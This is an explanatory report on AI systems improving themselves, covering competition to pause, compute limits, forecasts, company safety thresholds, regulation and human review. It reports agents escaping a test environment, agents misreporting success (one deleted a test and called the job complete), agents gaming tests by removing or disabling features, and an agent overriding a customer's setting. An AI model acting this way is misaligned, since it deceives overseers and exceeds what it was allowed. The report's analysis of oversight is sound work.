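If D = 1.5, a company does better by starting when it thinks its rival is more than one-third likely to start. If falling behind would lower its payoff by a further 1, the threshold drops to one-fifth. A company that fully accepts the safety arguments might therefore start because it doubts its rival will hold back. Reliable ways to check on rivals, such as those requested in the July letter, could keep both companies from starting even if neither changes its mind about the danger.

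People who agree that recursive self-improvement is dangerous can still disagree about when to start it, and a company can't easily promise to wait for conditions that nobody has agreed on. At an AI safety event in October, Conitzer joined a group that tried to list such conditions. Its members were all sceptical of going ahead, but their conditions ranged from fixing security holes to understanding how to align far more advanced systems. Conitzer thinks they were imagining different outcomes.

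Competition between countries also makes it harder to slow AI development. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, President Trump's administration has argued that international governance of AI would put the US at a disadvantage against China, though that position may be softening. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks a slowdown within the US alone probably wouldn't be enough. Amodei considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

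Most of this argument concerns pausing, which delays development far more than having a person approve each release. A five-day review adds about 3 percent to a six-month development cycle, so competition alone is a weak reason to drop it. Competition would become a stronger reason if cycles got shorter, but other constraints could prevent that.

### Computing power and slow experiments

Training a leading model takes months, however quickly agents write the code for it. Suppose a successor takes 12 months to develop, including 4 for the final training run. If AI does everything else 20 times as fast, the other 8 months shrink to 0.4 and the total falls to 4.4 months, so development is only 2.7 times as fast overall. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit how much faster the whole can get.

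OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. Anthropic thinks that even if AI fully automated its own development, the speed of progress would depend on the supply of computing power and the discovery of more efficient methods. Energy and chip production could also slow development.

These limits are reasons to expect slower self-improvement, but not continued human control, because none of them requires a person. Software can wait for a training run as well as an engineer can. The limits may still make human control easier, because a reviewer can examine a model's design and early results during a four-month run without delaying it.

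### Does self-revision level off?

Self-improvement may also slow because each round gains less than the one before. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, a paper from September, argue that this must happen when an agent can reach only a fixed set of changes. Let V₀ be the agent's starting score, B the best score it can reach, and η₁, η₂ and so on the gain in each round. Then

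η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V₀

An agent that solves 60 tasks and could never solve more than 80 can gain at most 20 more. It could gain 5 per round for four rounds, but no longer. If the rounds continue indefinitely, the gains have to shrink towards zero.

The limit can rise if the set of reachable changes grows. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that this can happen without changing the model's weights. For instance, an agent might write a script that runs each test in isolation and keep it for later rounds, so it could check fixes that it couldn't check before. The weights still set a final ceiling, but the agent could improve a great deal before reaching it. Safety checks that look for newly trained models might miss this growth. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which improved by editing only its scaffold, fits this idea, but its scores don't show whether the new scaffold made more tasks solvable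 or just made the system more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes solve.

In one experiment, agents had four rounds to fix each of 55 real software problems. The average gain in the best score so far fell from 0.156 to 0.068 to 0.029 with Claude Sonnet, and from 0.097 to 0.036 to 0.033 with the weaker Claude Haiku. But the agents stopped working on a problem once they had solved it, so later rounds had fewer and harder problems. An agent that solved half of the remaining problems each round would gain 50, 25 and then 12.5 percent of the total without getting worse at solving them.

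The researchers also examined 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company. In 70 percent of the sessions with more than one saved change, the changes got smaller as the session went on. They found the same pattern in 9,395 sessions from before programmers had AI tools. People often make large edits first and polish later, which would explain the decline even if there were no fixed set of reachable changes.

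The data therefore show that the gains shrink but not why. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues have proposed, but not run, an experiment to find out. It would keep the model the same and compare four scaffolds: one with no tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search code, and one that can write its own tools and keep them. Every agent would work through every round, even after solving a problem. If better scaffolds let the same model solve problems it never solved in many attempts without them, the set of reachable changes can grow without new weights. If they don't, the researchers' idea is wrong for those scaffolds.

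A self-improving AI system's progress can also level off when no person is involved. Shrinking gains would make full autonomy less rewarding, and perhaps less dangerous, but still possible.

### Can AI choose what to research?

A lack of research judgement is a better reason to think full autonomy isn't possible yet, because a system that can't choose its own direction needs someone to choose it. High-level planning is still a tiny fraction of what OpenAI's agents produce. Between January and July 2026, the agents' success rate rose for tasks of most lengths, but a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that were four to eight hours long.

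Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that recent progress is weak evidence that AI systems have this kind of judgement. Much of it came from training on problems whose answers a program can check, such as code and mathematics, and the benchmarks that measure it also use such problems. Salvaggio describes an experiment in which agents received research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference, and the papers' authors graded the agents' work. The agents could build the software for their experiments, but they didn't respond to feedback or start again when an approach was clearly failing.

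Salvaggio also expects copies of one model to converge on the same ideas. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found something similar in a group of 30 agents from the Claude family. Most failed on the same 23 of the 55 software problems, so a majority vote would have failed on those too. Agents from different companies might have made more varied mistakes, but the researchers didn't test any.

John Thickstun, a Cornell computer scientist, is sceptical for a different reason. Prominent researchers have tried for years to get AI models to train and improve new ones, and Thickstun told the Associated Press that their efforts have produced minor improvements but no big creative leaps.

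Anthropic replies that AI rarely advances through leaps. Ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, find out what breaks and fix it, and Claude is already good at that. Conitzer adds that AI has already come up with new research ideas, and that researchers sometimes find good ones just by trying many things. Thickstun's observation is no obstacle if steady improvement is enough, but if progress depends on rare new ideas, as Weston and Foerster believe, a system without them would eventually stall. Anthropic says it is unclear whether today's training methods can produce the missing judgement, but it thinks research taste may be another skill that models fail at for a time and then learn.

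### Forecasts and how to test them

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 percent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He bases this estimate on where he thinks current trends in the technology lead. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers much sooner, within a couple of months of November 2026, and to match the best experts in every field by 2030 or earlier. Salvaggio attributes forecasts like this to METR's estimate of the recent acceleration, combined with a belief that each improvement will speed up the next.

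Another method is to extend a measured trend. If the task length that METR measures keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow from 27 hours to a working month, or about 167 hours, around September 2027. Even if the trend held exactly, it wouldn't show that models can choose what to work on, because METR's tasks are well defined.

| Forecast | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
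| OpenAI: automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Agents choose research questions, and the results improve OpenAI's main models | In late 2027, people still have to step in on most day-long tasks |
| Clark, in Axios: over 60 percent chance that AI fully trains its successor by the end of 2028 | A developer's records show that AI made every decision in training a better model | People still choose the training recipe or rescue failing runs |
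| Patel, in Salvaggio: AI equals the best AI researchers by early 2027 | Agents match top researchers on unpublished questions, with graders who don't know which work is whose | By mid-2027, agents still can't recognise a failing approach |
| METR's trend, extended: month-long tasks by about September 2027 | New models keep to the trend on tasks of that length | The doubling time grows, or long tasks without clear answers lag far behind |

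A single outcome can't settle a forecast like Clark's. A sceptic might give the same event a 10 percent chance. If the event happens, Clark will have given it six times the probability the sceptic did. If it doesn't, the sceptic will have given that outcome only 2.25 times the probability Clark did, so it would be weaker evidence for the sceptic's forecast than the event would be for Clark's.

All four forecasts could come true while people still approve every release. Outsiders would need to know who can reject a new model, how long they have to examine it and how often they reject one to test whether developers will keep people in charge. A low rejection rate could mean that the models are good or that the reviewers approve almost anything. A company could find out which by secretly adding known faults to some test versions and counting how many its reviewers catch.

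## What rules limit self-improvement and unsupervised updates?

Most written limits on self-improvement are policies that AI companies set for themselves. Governments also regulate some products that keep learning, such as medical devices, and a few laws now cover the most powerful general-purpose models. None of these rules requires a person to approve every change an AI system makes to itself.

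### Company thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company's safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. Three leading developers have thresholds for AI that does AI research: Anthropic in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, and Google DeepMind in the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*.

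| Company | Threshold | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or automation has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress | Security and safety projects, with progress reports that outsiders review |
| OpenAI (High) | AI helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
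| OpenAI (Critical) | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind (acceleration) | AI has made progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Stronger security, and a written safety argument before large-scale internal use |
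| Google DeepMind (automation) | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | The same, with a higher standard of security |

Anthropic defines a doubled pace as two years of normal progress in one year. Because gains multiply, this squares the yearly gain. If larger training runs and better methods each bring a threefold gain in a normal year, together they bring a ninefold gain. A year at double the pace would then bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

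The new pace must be double the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and also double the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without such help. If progress ran at 1 unit a year and then sped up to 1.5 before AI contributed much, the threshold would be at least double the faster rate, or 3 units a year.

Anthropic revised this definition in July 2026. Under the new version, the threshold isn't met if overall progress is steady or slowing, however much of it comes from AI. For example, if progress would have fallen to 0.4 units a year without AI, but AI kept it at 1, progress would be 2.5 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Anthropic would still expect the trend to continue rather than accelerate. The revision makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway self-improvement, but a company could depend almost entirely on AI for its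 research without crossing it.

Once it meets the threshold, Anthropic plans to research better defences against the most capable attackers and to log all critical AI development work. AI will search these logs for signs of trouble from staff or AI systems. The company also plans to check Claude's behaviour systematically and to test its safeguards. It wants these tests to find more ways around the safeguards than its bug-bounty participants do, who are outsiders rewarded for finding flaws. It doesn't promise to pause or to have a person approve each change.

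According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing if its safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic now promises to delay either when it has a clear lead, so that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or when all competitors that will soon have one have strong safeguards and Anthropic needs to catch up. Neither condition covers a close race against careless competitors, when a company would be most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic argues that pausing alone could let the least careful developers set the pace, but says it would strongly consider a pause in other situations too.

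OpenAI's promise to halt is stricter, but it applies only at a level of ability that would already be very dangerous. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI has never defined which safeguards would let development resume or what makes a research agent "superhuman". OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly risky system without them, provided OpenAI announces the change and stays more protective than the competitor.

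### How Anthropic met its threshold

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR, the independent evaluator, agreed, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

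Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July. According to the review *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company rated the risk from automated research as low but was less sure than before. Models now scored too well on its best tests for those tests to measure further improvement.

The public and private versions of this report differed on how close Anthropic was to the threshold. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

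METR published its review of the report on 5 November. It calculated that figures in the private version implied an acceleration of 1.97 times and found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. The dispute was therefore more about how clearly Anthropic had warned the public than about whether those models were dangerous.

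Zinner traces how Anthropic revised the warning to investors in its share filings.

| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | This had already happened in the past, and it might "imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

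The day before the last of these filings, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading. Cotra had already concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

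Relying on forecasts lets a company act before the evidence is complete. By the time test scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind the new models is already over. But outsiders can't check the forecast. Anthropic hasn't said which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when. It also had METR remove forecasts for future models from its published assessment.

Little has visibly changed as a result. Anthropic removed a statement from its filing that said none of its current models exceeded the threshold, and said it was evaluating the implications. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of its policy as current on 2 December. Anthropic explains in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it completed one of the planned measures in October, before the announcement. This was an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, which it had compared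 with bug-bounty results on its biological weapons filters. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research is a voluntary step towards the laws that Amodei has proposed.

The most important consequence may be a more thorough outside review. Under the policy, reviewers of a risk report receive everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. But the minimum rule requires this only when the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold. Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 hasn't crossed it, so it could argue that the rule doesn't apply yet, although its plans for after the threshold also include outside review. The next risk report, due by mid-February 2027, should show which interpretation Anthropic chose.

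### Plans that regulators approve in advance

Cursor's Composer can change every five hours, which is too often for any regulator to fully reassess it each time. Regulators of other products, which change less often, have dealt with this problem by approving some changes in advance.

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in medicine or hiring, to complete an assessment before putting them on the market. A substantial change then requires a new assessment. Under Article 43, a change to a system that keeps learning doesn't count as substantial if the provider planned it and included it in the documents for the first assessment. These rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in 2025 to postpone them.

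In the United States, a 2022 law lets the Food and Drug Administration approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make and how it will build and test them. It also assesses their risks and benefits. If the manufacturer follows the plan, it can make those changes without a new application.

A 2019 FDA discussion paper gives the example of a program in an intensive care unit that reads a patient's heart signal, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. Its manufacturer plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms without missing more emergencies. Suppose the plan allows changes only to how the program interprets these three signals. It also requires a new version to catch at least 380 of 400 recorded emergencies (invented figures) and give fewer false alarms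 than the current one.

| Version | Emergencies caught, out of 400 | False alarms per 1,000 patient-days | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 380 | 200 | In use |
| A | 384 | 140 | The manufacturer may release it |
| B | 360 | 90 | It fails, because it misses more emergencies |
| C | 384, and predicts some 15 minutes ahead | 140 | It needs a new application |

The plan rules out version B because the manufacturer and the FDA agreed in advance that fewer false alarms can't make up for missed emergencies. Nurses might still prefer it because it interrupts them less. Version C might be the best of all, but it comes with a new medical claim that nobody has reviewed, and the FDA's paper treats a similar change as outside the plan.

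Software could retrain the program, run the test and install a version that passes. A person has to step in when a version fails, when the manufacturer wants a change outside the plan, or when the alarm does worse in hospitals than it did in the test. People also have to set the pass mark carefully. A version that catches 94 percent of emergencies would still catch at least 380 of 400 nearly one time in four. If the manufacturer tested five such versions, each on fresh cases, the chance that at least one passed would be about three in four. The plan should limit the number of attempts or require a larger test.

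### Could this work for general-purpose models?

The hospital alarm only flags unstable patients, and doctors can check afterwards whether it was right. A general-purpose model does thousands of tasks, many with no agreed right answer. A plan covering every change to such a model would have to list abilities its developers haven't thought of yet.

A narrower plan could still cover a product built on the model. The plan for the bug-fixing agent could let it change its own prompts and time limits, but not its access to customers' files or the tests used to evaluate it. Each new version would have to fix at least as many bugs as the old one on 400 fresh jobs and refuse at least as many harmful requests. A version that passed would go to 1 percent of customers first. An engineer would have to approve any change outside those limits, and would investigate if customers started undoing more of the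 agent's fixes.

Limits on self-improvement have to cover how the system behaves as well as which parts of it can change. The coding agent that Shao and colleagues tested became far less likely to refuse harmful requests when only its memory changed. That agent would have passed under a plan that allowed any change to memory and tested only bug fixing.

Advance approval suits a successor model much less well, because developers build one to gain abilities that the old model lacked. They could agree in advance on the tests it must pass, the evidence they will collect and who can reject it. But it would have some abilities that nobody had assessed when they wrote the plan, like version C's early warnings. Advance approval suits frequent small updates to a product with a clear purpose, and a new leading model would still need its own review.

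### Laws on frontier models

The EU and California have the most developed laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning possible large-scale harm across the EU, if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider of such a model must assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

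A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives companies one way to show that they comply. Signatories must consider both the loss of human control and a model's ability to improve itself or automate AI research. They must generally use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. For their most capable models, they must update their reports to the EU's AI Office at least every six months, a period in which a product like Composer could go through several hundred versions.

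The EU rules are weaker for models that stay inside the company. The Act's main duties begin when a provider puts a model on the market, and the Act exempts some research and purely internal use. Lawyers can argue over whether the exemption covers a model that helps to build a commercial successor. Anthropic has a model called Model 2 that it doesn't plan to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A law that applies only at release might never cover such a model, even if the model helped to build one that millions of people use.

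California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers' internal use of their own models. It applies to developers of models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, with the strictest rules for those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in immediate danger.

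SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework but lets the company choose the thresholds. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also small for a company that spends far more than that on a single training run. The framework that binds a company in California may not be its best-known safety policy. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and uses separate documents to meet legal requirements. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for California and the EU, which includes risk levels for loss of control and procedures for reporting incidents to authorities. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law.

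SB 53 also requires a company to publish a report before releasing a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. Hundreds of small updates could add up to a large change even if none was substantial. A regulator could close this loophole by comparing each version with the last fully reviewed version rather than the one immediately before it.

Other governments use similar triggers. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, will require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, includes safety duties for models trained with very large amounts of computing power. China requires security assessments for many public generative AI services, but its 2023 rules exempt developers that don't offer their systems to the public. A Chinese company could therefore run an improvement loop internally without triggering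 those rules.

### Proposals from late 2026

In November, Amodei proposed principles for a US law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside leading companies and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This waiting period would target recursive self-improvement, in which each system helps build a better one, more directly than any law now in force.

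Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competition. Compulsory tests cost a small company proportionately more than a large one. But only a few companies can afford to train leading models, so a rule that applies above a high computing threshold would exempt most start-ups. The objection is stronger if large companies help design the tests or choose the evaluators.

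The wait may also be too short to matter, as the forecast by Gould and Bostock suggests. Sixty days might not be long enough for a thorough review, since METR spent 78 days on its assessment at Anthropic and published the results a week later. Evaluators would have to start with their tests ready and their access agreed. A company could also try to avoid the wait by building several slightly stronger models instead of one much stronger one. The law could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a wait.

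Anthropic had already been circulating a confidential bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

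A court hearing would make it harder for a government to block a model for political reasons, but it would be difficult to prove imminent danger from a system that becomes slightly less safe with each generation. By the time the danger was imminent, the system might already have helped to build several successors. A law could instead let the government order a short pause when a company misses a required test, and require a court hearing only for longer bans. Amodei's November principles go further than the leaked bill because they would let the government act before a risky training run.

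On 30 November, the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office. He plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the agreement could include the countries whose companies are most likely to build self-improving systems.

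The G20's breadth could also weaken the agreement, because countries that compete over AI may accept general principles more readily than inspections of their leading companies. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the Trump administration, already wary of international governance, has encouraged companies to police themselves. The talks could also delay British legislation. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. If the talks take years, Britain may have neither the principles nor a law in the meantime.

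To prevent sign-offs without real review, the agreement would also have to specify who can stop a release, what evidence they must see and how much time they get to examine it.

### Scaffolds that change between reviews

Most of these rules apply to models, but an agent can also become more capable through changes to its scaffold, as AIDE²'s results showed. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues point out that companies test models with good scaffolds but schedule new assessments around training. If an agent rewrites its scaffold the week after an assessment, the company might not re-examine it until the next one.

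The EU code handles this better than a rule based only on training, because it requires companies to reconsider a model's risks if new tools significantly change what it can do. Better scaffolds would also eventually trigger Anthropic's threshold for the pace of progress if they sped up the company's research, but perhaps not until months after the scaffolds changed.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues want auditors to track the scaffold as well as the model. A full review of every edit would be impractical, and many edits that expand what an agent can do would be harmless. A company could instead run a fixed set of safety tests automatically after each rewrite. It could require a full review if the agent's success rate has risen by, say, 5 percentage points since the last one, or if the agent has gained access to a new kind of tool.

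### Companies that judge themselves

Companies usually decide for themselves whether they have crossed a threshold. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer make the final decision on risk reports and on what to release or develop. A report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only if Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that competitors would pose similar risks anyway.

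After OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July, outside experts questioned why the company hadn't rated the model involved Critical for cybersecurity. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that OpenAI needed to explain its threshold much more fully if this incident didn't cross it, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). OpenAI later concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in a newer model. A company that assesses its own models can therefore reach a conclusion it doesn't welcome, but it still controls when it does so.

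Companies can also change a threshold as they approach it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects companies to revise or ignore a threshold if crossing it seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed it even if it technically falls short. Anthropic revised its research threshold on 8 July, a week before the end of the period covered by its August report. The revision probably didn't decide the result, since it excluded cases where progress was steady or slowing, and Anthropic's was speeding up. But the timing still makes it harder for outsiders to trust the rule.

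There is also evidence of caution. Webull reports that in August Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", even though it thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. But the same report revealed a serious lapse in which Anthropic's filters against biological weapons work had not run on millions of conversations with contractors for eleven months.

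### Evaluators who depend on access

An outside evaluator can challenge a company's judgement, but the company usually decides what the evaluator sees. METR got more access from Anthropic than it had expected, and its acceleration assessment was unusually thorough. But METR worked from records and interviews. It did not ask for or receive permission to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the company's redactions made METR's work harder to check.

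A separate METR review had even less formal independence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company had the right to block publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but if a company did block a review, readers would never learn about it.

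Evaluators also have reasons to stay on good terms with the companies they assess. Even an unpaid evaluator such as METR could lose its access after a critical review. Anthropic's policy is meant to reduce this problem by excluding reviewers with a financial interest in the company and requiring the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers can publish their concerns as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

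According to the critique of OpenAI's red line, outside groups tested GPT-5.5 for biological risks, hacking and deliberate underperformance, but not for self-improvement. Outside testing might matter most for self-improvement, because OpenAI has a strong commercial reason to keep automating its research.

Governments could compel access instead of relying on invitations. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should demand METR's full findings from Anthropic. The European Commission can already evaluate general-purpose models and require access to them, including their source code, to check compliance or investigate systemic risks. It could use that power on an improvement loop only if the EU AI Act covered the model and the Commission had staff who could understand the evidence.

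## What do engineers do when AI does the engineering?

A company's engineers have to supervise an improvement loop every day, while regulators and outside evaluators examine it from time to time. As AI takes over the coding, this supervision takes up more of the engineers' week.

### The work that remains

Suppose the company with the bug-fixing agent now lets the agent write every change to its own code. An engineer can still have seven things to do for a single update.

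The engineer's first task is to choose the goal. The logs show that the agent is slow on large projects, which annoys many customers, and that in about one job in 200 it gets rid of a bug by removing the feature that contains it. The engineer can't tell from the logs which problem is worse, but chooses to work on the missing features because a customer who loses one may stop trusting all the agent's other fixes.

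Next the engineer writes the acceptance tests, using 100 past jobs in which an agent could avoid harder work by removing the feature. The new version must keep the feature in at least 98 of them and fix as many ordinary bugs as before. Ten more jobs come from customers who wanted a feature removed, so an agent that never removed anything would also fail.

The engineer also limits what the agent can change and spend. The agent can change its prompts and tools, but not the tests or its access to customers' files. It needs approval to spend more than $3,000 on trial runs.

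The agent soon reports that its change has passed the test, and the engineer has to judge the evidence. The engineer reads fifteen finished jobs and finds three in which the feature is still in the code but switched off. The test had checked only that the feature existed, so the engineer adds a check that it works and sends the change back. The next version passes but takes a fifth longer per job. The engineer decides that the delay is acceptable and approves a release to 1 percent of customers.

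Four days later, the agent, which now prioritizes keeping features working, switches on a payment option that one customer had disabled on legal advice. The engineer stops the release, looks for other customers with the same problem, finds six and warns them. The engineer and the company also have to explain the decision and put things right, because the agent can list the steps it took but can't pay compensation or lose its job.

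Judging evidence is harder when agents overstate their success. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions for Transluce, an AI research group. Agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2 percent of the sessions. One agent that was converting a set of tests deleted one it couldn't convert, then reported the conversion as complete.

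### How far the work has shifted

By autumn 2026 Claude was writing 90 percent of its own code, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), a report on Anthropic's October share filing. According to Infobae's report on the same filing, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic's figure for the second quarter was 8 times. Either output per engineer rose more than fivefold in a few months, or the two figures measure different things.

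Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, studied the company's staff in more detail. By August, the agents that employees directed interactively were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, puts the ratio at 19 to 1 in the research organisation. It also reports that the number of code changes per engineer had risen 5.1 times since December 2025. Long-winded code inflates this count less than it would a line count, though splitting work into smaller changes would raise it.

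The study compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't. The adopters began to add much more code, and engineers deleted or reversed agent-written code no more often than human-written code. That suggests the extra code worked, although unused code can also be left in place. The engineers also chose when to adopt agents, so the most productive may have started first.

Outside Anthropic, people and agents seem to divide the work in a similar way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. For each session, a model listed the meaningful decisions and classified each as the person's or Claude's. People made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20 percent of the execution decisions, such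 as which files to change and which commands to run. In a typical session, the person gave about four instructions, and Claude took around ten actions in response to each.

People who knew more about their task delegated more and succeeded more often. The strictest measure of success required firm evidence, such as passing tests.

| | Novice at the task | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's actions per instruction | 5 | 12 (experts) |
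| Words Claude wrote per instruction | 600 | 3,200 (experts) |
| Sessions with verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| Sessions abandoned after hitting trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone but novices) |

The knowledge that mattered was knowledge of the problem rather than of programming. An accountant who had never used Python would count as an expert if they knew exactly which rules a script must enforce. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for everyone else.

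One weakness of these results is that models rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make its user look like a novice. The study also excluded agents that run without a person in the conversation. These agents make up a substantial share of use, and people probably make fewer of the planning decisions when using them.

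There is less evidence on how companies that don't sell AI models have changed, and much of it comes from their AI suppliers. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) is based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising people's roles around it. All 58 companies were Anthropic's customers, so the study can't show what happened at companies that tried AI and gave up. It is therefore more useful as an account of changing roles than as evidence of how well AI works.

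### The review bottleneck

Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster experiments can make AI progress, applies to review as well. If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

A project might need nine days of building and one day of human review. If AI builds ten times as fast, building takes 0.9 days and the whole project takes 1.9 days instead of ten, which is about 5.3 times as fast. Review grows from a tenth of the total time to more than half. Even if building took no time, the day of review would remain, so the project could never go more than ten times as fast.

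The faster AI builds, the more a company gains by cutting review.

| Building speed | Overall speed with a full day of review | Overall speed with half a day | Gain from halving review |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 1 | 1.05 | 5% |
| 10 times as fast | 5.3 | 7.1 | 36% |
| 100 times as fast | 9.2 | 16.9 | 85% |

By risking a bad release, a manager could once save 5 percent of the schedule and can now save over a quarter. The calculation also assumes no more to review than before. If AI writes code that takes twice as long to read, review takes two days and the project goes only 3.4 times as fast. Hiring more reviewers lets a company run more projects at once, but it shortens a single project only if the reviewers can split the reading.

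Engineers at Anthropic already cannot read everything their AI agents write. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, cites an estimate from the staff study of how long people would need to read what their agents write in a week. It would take 12 hours in marketing and communications and 424 hours in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. An engineer who spent a 40-hour week reading would get through less than a tenth of the output.

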